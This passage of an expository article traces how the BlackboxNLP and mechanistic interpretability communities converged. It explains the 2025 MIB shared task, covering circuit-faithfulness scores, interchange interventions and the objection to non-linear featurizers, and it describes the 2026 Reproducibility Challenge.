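The gap was still there a year later. In a slide for Wiegreffe's 2024 talk, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the mechanistic interpretability community rarely attended ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". The slides also include a prompt for a show of hands from people who identified with the NLP interpretability community, then from those who identified with the mechanistic one, but not the results.

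BlackboxNLP's 2025 call for papers lists mechanistic interpretability as one of 12 topics, with separate entries for probing and for explanation methods such as saliency. The 2026 call lists it as one of 16. The organizers describe it as reverse engineering, which is close to what Olah meant. In the broad cultural sense, the term would have covered nearly the whole list, and in the broad technical sense it would have included probing. The lists show that BlackboxNLP welcomes this type of research, but not that the two communities have merged.

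Submissions rose from 66 to 91 in 2024, according to BlackboxNLP (2024). Some of the growth may have come from mechanistic interpretability researchers, but interest in language models was also growing everywhere, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

Individual researchers' participation in both communities' events is better evidence of merging. In 2024, Nanda, Mor Geva and four others organized the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability, at ICML. Geva had co-written a poster at BlackboxNLP 2022 that Nanda's glossary mentions among related techniques. The schedule, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (ICML, 2024), begins with a talk by Bau and lists Saphra and Geiger as panelists. The announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), invited work that wasn't "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

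Bau and Geiger then co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long agenda for the field, with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organization Apollo Research. In August 2025, Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* about a forthcoming meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire had organized.

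Most of this movement has been in one direction. Academics with ties to BlackboxNLP have joined events and projects under the mechanistic label, but there is less sign of researchers from the newer community adopting BlackboxNLP as their venue. The two groups now share a label, many methods and some prominent members, but the newer community has kept a separate meeting. In August 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) announced that it would next meet that December at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference.

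## The 2025 shared task and the 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

BlackboxNLP attempted a shared task in 2020, but it drew little response. The 2025 shared task was about mechanistic interpretability in the narrow technical sense. It used a benchmark that Wiegreffe had helped build. Entrants had to find the parts of a model that cause its behavior, and the organizers checked their answers by changing those parts.

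### Wiegreffe's part

The benchmark is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) explained in *MIB* that researchers often compared new methods with older ones on ad hoc tests, which made it hard to know whether the field was improving.

Wiegreffe is the third of the paper's 23 authors, after joint first authors Aaron Mueller and Atticus Geiger. According to the paper's list of contributions, she led the benchmark's tracks with Mueller and Geiger and is named first among the six people who created the datasets.

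One MIB dataset came from her own research. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied how language models answer multiple-choice questions, which requires both knowing the answer and matching it to the right letter. To isolate the matching, the paper used questions that contain their own answers. For example, one states that a box is brown, then asks for its color and offers four choices labeled A to D. Because the question requires no outside knowledge, a model that gets it wrong probably has trouble with the format. MIB uses an expanded set of 260 questions.

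Wiegreffe did not organize the 2025 workshop, and she was not one of the eight people who wrote the shared task report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). According to the workshop's website, "workshop organizers and MIB creators" would evaluate the entries, but the site does not name them (BlackboxNLP, 2025). She may have been one of the judges, but that description is not evidence that she was.

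### Models, tasks and rules

The organizers published the call, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), on May 14 and set an August 1 deadline for results. Entrants worked with four models whose weights anyone can download: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They range from 117 million parameters (GPT-2 Small) to 8 billion (Llama-3.1). All four are far smaller than the leading models of 2025, so a method that did well on them might not work on the leading models.

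The tasks were also simple. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The others were addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, the color questions, and grade-school science questions from a dataset called ARC. One track also used RAVEL, a set of questions about cities. The organizers used only combinations of model and task in which the model got at least 75% of the answers right, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability the model lacks.

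Entrants could develop their methods on public data, but the organizers scored them on a private test set. In the indirect-object task, this set contained names and objects that did not appear in the public data.

### How to score a circuit

In the circuit track, entrants had to find the components and connections that a model uses for a task. The components are mostly attention heads and the larger blocks of a layer, and the connections between them are called edges. A typical method scores every edge by importance and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit.

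To test a circuit, the scorer runs the model on a sentence but replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from a counterfactual input, a related text that often has a different right answer. For the sentence about the apple, the right answer is Mary, and a counterfactual could swap the names so that the right answer becomes John. If the circuit is responsible for the answer, the model should still answer Mary after the replacement.

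Mueller and colleagues measure this with circuit faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network and C is the circuit. The symbol ∅ stands for the empty circuit, which means that the scorer has replaced every component. The function m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. In the example it is the model's score for Mary minus its score for John, where the scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. (Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. That reverses the sign of every m and leaves f the same.)

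In an invented example, the full network scores Mary 4 points higher than John, so m(N) = 4. With everything replaced, it scores John 1 point higher, so m(∅) = −1. With only the circuit intact, it scores Mary 3 points higher, so m(C) = 3. Then f = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which means the circuit recovers 80% of the difference between the empty circuit and the full network.

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit gives the right answer the same advantage over the wrong one as the full network does. The value can go above 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push the full network toward John, because the circuit then gives Mary a larger advantage than the full network does. If m(C) were 9 in the example, f would be 2.

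Whether 2 is a good result depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which parts help the model answer correctly would be pleased with it. Someone who wants to know how the model really works would not, because the circuit lacks parts that matter. Researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for both purposes, so Mueller and colleagues split it into two scores:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C<sub>k</sub>) dk, rewards circuits that perform well. Higher is better.
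- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C<sub>k</sub>)| dk, penalizes any departure from the full network, in either direction. Zero is best.

In both formulas, k is the share of the network's edges that the circuit may contain. A bigger circuit usually scores better because it leaves out less, so integrating over k prevents a method from winning merely by choosing a convenient size. The organizers estimated the integral by testing nine circuits per method, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the edges.

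The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method finds circuits with f = 1 at almost every size and another finds circuits with f = 2. The first has a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of about 0. The second has a CPR of about 2, which is better, and a CMD of about 1, which is worse.

CMD is also easy to misread. Half of the range of k lies above 50%, so a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the full network would score about 0.75 rather than 1. Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

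### The circuit entries

Three teams entered eight methods and had to compare them with strong baselines. The most direct baseline applies activation patching to one edge at a time and measures the effect, but this is very slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once from the model's gradients, which are also used to train it. A refinement that uses integrated gradients repeats this estimate over several steps, and it did best overall in MIB.

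The slow, exact method did not always give the best result. For indirect objects in Qwen-2.5, Mueller and colleagues measured a CMD of 0.49 for it, against 0.01 and 0.02 for the two refined estimates. They had run it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also note that removing many edges together may not have the effect that removing each one separately suggests.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. They averaged the importance scores from several versions of attribution patching. They also used one version as a starting point for edge pruning, a slower and more precise method. A hybrid that averaged all of these scores did best.

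Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues worked on how to choose edges after scoring them. An edge could seem helpful in some samples of the data and harmful in others, so they resampled the data many times and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimization program. The third team, Nicolò Brunello and colleagues, scored complete paths from the model's input to its output instead of single edges.

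| Task and model | Score | Best baseline | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | CPR (higher is better) | 2.30 | 2.43, hybrid ensemble |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | CPR | 1.63 | 1.88, hybrid ensemble |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | CPR | 1.63 | 0.35, path scoring |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | CMD (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.04, hybrid ensemble |
| ARC (easy questions), Gemma-2 | CMD | 0.04 | 0.03, edge selection |
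| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | CMD | 0.09 | 0.45, edge selection |

Arad and colleagues are too generous when they write that all the entries performed especially well, with scores better than or comparable to the strongest baselines. Path scoring nearly matched the best baseline on GPT-2, with a CPR of 2.24, but fell far behind on Qwen-2.5. The gains in CMD were tiny, partly because the baselines were already close to zero.

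The edge-selection method's score of 0.45 is the clearest failure on a larger model. On the same questions, its CPR was 1.22, higher than any baseline that selects individual edges. The most likely explanation is that its circuits left out parts of Llama-3.1 that make the right answer less likely, so they performed well without behaving like the full model.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the score. They did not compare running times. The ensemble team submitted results only for the three model-task combinations required for a ranking, so it is unknown whether its method works on the larger models.

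MIB also includes a small model that its creators trained to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so the edges a method finds can be checked directly. None of the entries has a score on this model. Some entries found circuits that imitate a model better, but the results do not show whether they found more of the true mechanism.

### Causal variables and the carried digit

The other track was about what a model computes before it gives an answer. Someone who adds 17 and 25 on paper gets 12 from the last digits, writes down 2 and carries 1. The carried digit is a causal variable, because changing it changes the answer. The question is whether a language model also computes a carried digit, and if so, where.

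Mueller and colleagues test this with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching aimed at a single variable:

1. Take 17 + 25 as the base problem and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual. The base problem has a carried digit of 1 and the counterfactual has 0.
2. Work out what should happen if the base problem used the counterfactual's carried digit. The last digit stays 2, but the tens now add up to 3 instead of 4, so the answer becomes 32 instead of 42.
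3. Run the language model on 30 + 47 and save the part of its activations that supposedly holds the carried digit.
4. Run the model on 17 + 25 with that part replaced by the saved one. An answer of 32 supports the claim that this part holds the carried digit.

An answer of 42 would mean the replacement had no effect. An answer of 77, the sum of the other problem, would suggest the researcher had moved much more than the carried digit. A method's score is the percentage of such pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer.

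The hard part is choosing what to replace, because a variable may be spread over many neurons that also hold other information. Entrants therefore supplied a featurizer, a reversible function that transforms the activations so that the variable is easier to separate. After the replacement, its inverse turns the result back into ordinary activations. The strongest baseline, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activations by training on examples of the variable.

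The baseline results matter for the dispute over sparse autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than the model's ordinary neurons for isolating a known variable, and often worse. For the carried digit in Llama-3.1, neurons scored 47% and sparse autoencoder features 38%. The comparison favors DAS because it learns from the variable it has to find, but neurons have no such advantage over sparse autoencoders. The features could still be useful for discovering variables that nobody has thought of, which MIB does not test.

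Only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track. Eight of its nine members also belonged to the ensemble team. It submitted two extensions of DAS. During training, the "non-linear" version passes the features through a small neural network, which can combine them in ways that a rotation cannot. The simpler "orthogonal" version applies only a fixed function, tanh, to each feature.

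These are the results for Llama-3.1, as percentages averaged over the model's layers:

| Variable | DAS baseline | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent (RAVEL) | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country (RAVEL) | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language (RAVEL) | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right choice (multiple choice) | 77 | no entry | 81 |
| Carried digit (addition) | 54 | 53 | no entry |

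RAVEL is a demanding test because a replacement must change one fact about a city without disturbing the others. If a researcher replaces Paris's country with Tokyo's, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but that its continent is still Europe. Gains of 8 to 12 points over DAS are substantial.

Every method failed on the carried digit. In Gemma-2, no baseline scored better than chance, and in Llama-3.1, the orthogonal entry did not improve on DAS. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a variable for the carried digit at all. A model could add correctly in some other way, and a low score would then be the right result because there would be no such variable to find.

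### The objection to non-linear featurizers

A high score in this track can be misleading. Arad and colleagues cite Denis Sutter and co-authors, who argued that sufficiently flexible non-linear featurizers can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. If a model stores the digits 7 and 5 but never computes a carried digit, a powerful featurizer could learn to compute the carry from those two digits. The intervention might then produce the expected 32, and the researcher would credit the model with a step the featurizer performed.

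NLP researchers had seen this problem before, when probes succeeded on Zhang and Bowman's random network. An intervention is normally stronger evidence than a probe, but that advantage shrinks when the tool used to intervene can do much of the computation itself.

Two results count against dismissing the 2025 gains. On RAVEL, the orthogonal featurizer did about as well as the more flexible non-linear one, so the extra flexibility does not explain the higher scores. The orthogonal featurizer also failed to find the carried digit, which it should have found if it could find anything. Neither result rules out this problem for the non-linear featurizer, which has no score on the carried digit.

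Banning non-linear methods would not solve the problem, because a model may store some variables in a form that no rotation can separate. Mueller and colleagues mention this as another possible reason for the poor results on addition. Arad and colleagues argue that researchers need more controls to show that a variable belongs to the model and not to the featurizer. One control would be to train the same featurizer on a network with random weights. If it scored just as well there, its score on the trained model would not be evidence that the variable belongs to that model.

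### How much the shared task achieved

The response was larger than in 2020 but still small. Two of the four teams overlapped, so there were roughly three separate groups. The edge-selection team included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who also helped organize the workshop and co-wrote the shared-task report. Automatic scoring on private data leaves little room for favoritism, but four of the team's seven members had helped create MIB and knew it better than an outsider could.

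*The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* contains papers by all three circuit teams but none by the causal-variable team. The workshop's organizers planned a roundtable on the shared task. They kept the MIB leaderboard open afterward, so researchers can still enter later methods on the same terms.

### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

For 2026 the organizers shifted their focus from new methods to existing results, inviting researchers to choose a published paper and check how well its findings hold up.

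The call, BlackboxNLP (2026), has four themes:

- **Baselines:** comparing the published method with stronger alternatives, including random and trivial ones. A method that beats only a badly tuned rival has not shown much.
- **Ablation:** removing parts of a method to see which ones produce the gain. For a method like the 2025 edge-selection entry, this would mean leaving out each of its three steps in turn.
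- **Generalizability:** trying the method on other models, tasks or software.
- **Benchmarking and evaluation:** measuring the results in another way, for instance by asking people whether the method is useful in practice.

Several failures prompted the challenge. Maxime Méloux and colleagues described the most serious one in a 2025 paper on the "dead salmons" of AI interpretability. The name refers to a brain-imaging study in which a careless analysis found signs of thought in a dead fish. The organizers cite the paper's finding that probing, sparse autoencoders, causal analysis and methods that score input words can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This extends the 2018 warning about probes to most of the field's main tools, including the causal methods that researchers had adopted partly because probes were unreliable.

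Other problems were narrower. Gerard Boxo and colleagues reported that some probes rely on clues in the text rather than on the property they are supposed to detect. Wes Gurnee found that sparse autoencoders' errors in reconstructing a model's activations change the model's output more than random errors of the same size. Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found it hard to make practical use of activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

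Gurnee's and Jakkli's reports were posts on LessWrong, a forum many NLP researchers had not known about a few years earlier. By 2026, the workshop's organizers were citing posts there as evidence about their own methods.

They also cite a more encouraging 2025 finding by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov that sparse autoencoders steer a model's output well if the researcher selects the right features. A disappointing result may therefore reflect how people used a tool rather than the tool itself, and a careful reproduction can help to determine which.

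The organizers welcome negative results as evidence of where a claim stops being true. In their call for papers, they acknowledged that such work is usually hard to publish, and asked for proper controls, effect sizes, and tests on other data and models. They describe the aim as enriching earlier work, not questioning its validity. That distinction is hard to maintain, because an explanation that looks as good on a random network as on a trained one does call the original finding into question.

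Entries were due at the end of July, and BlackboxNLP scheduled the workshop for October 28, 2026, in Budapest. These announcements all predate the workshop, so they don't include the number of entries or any findings.
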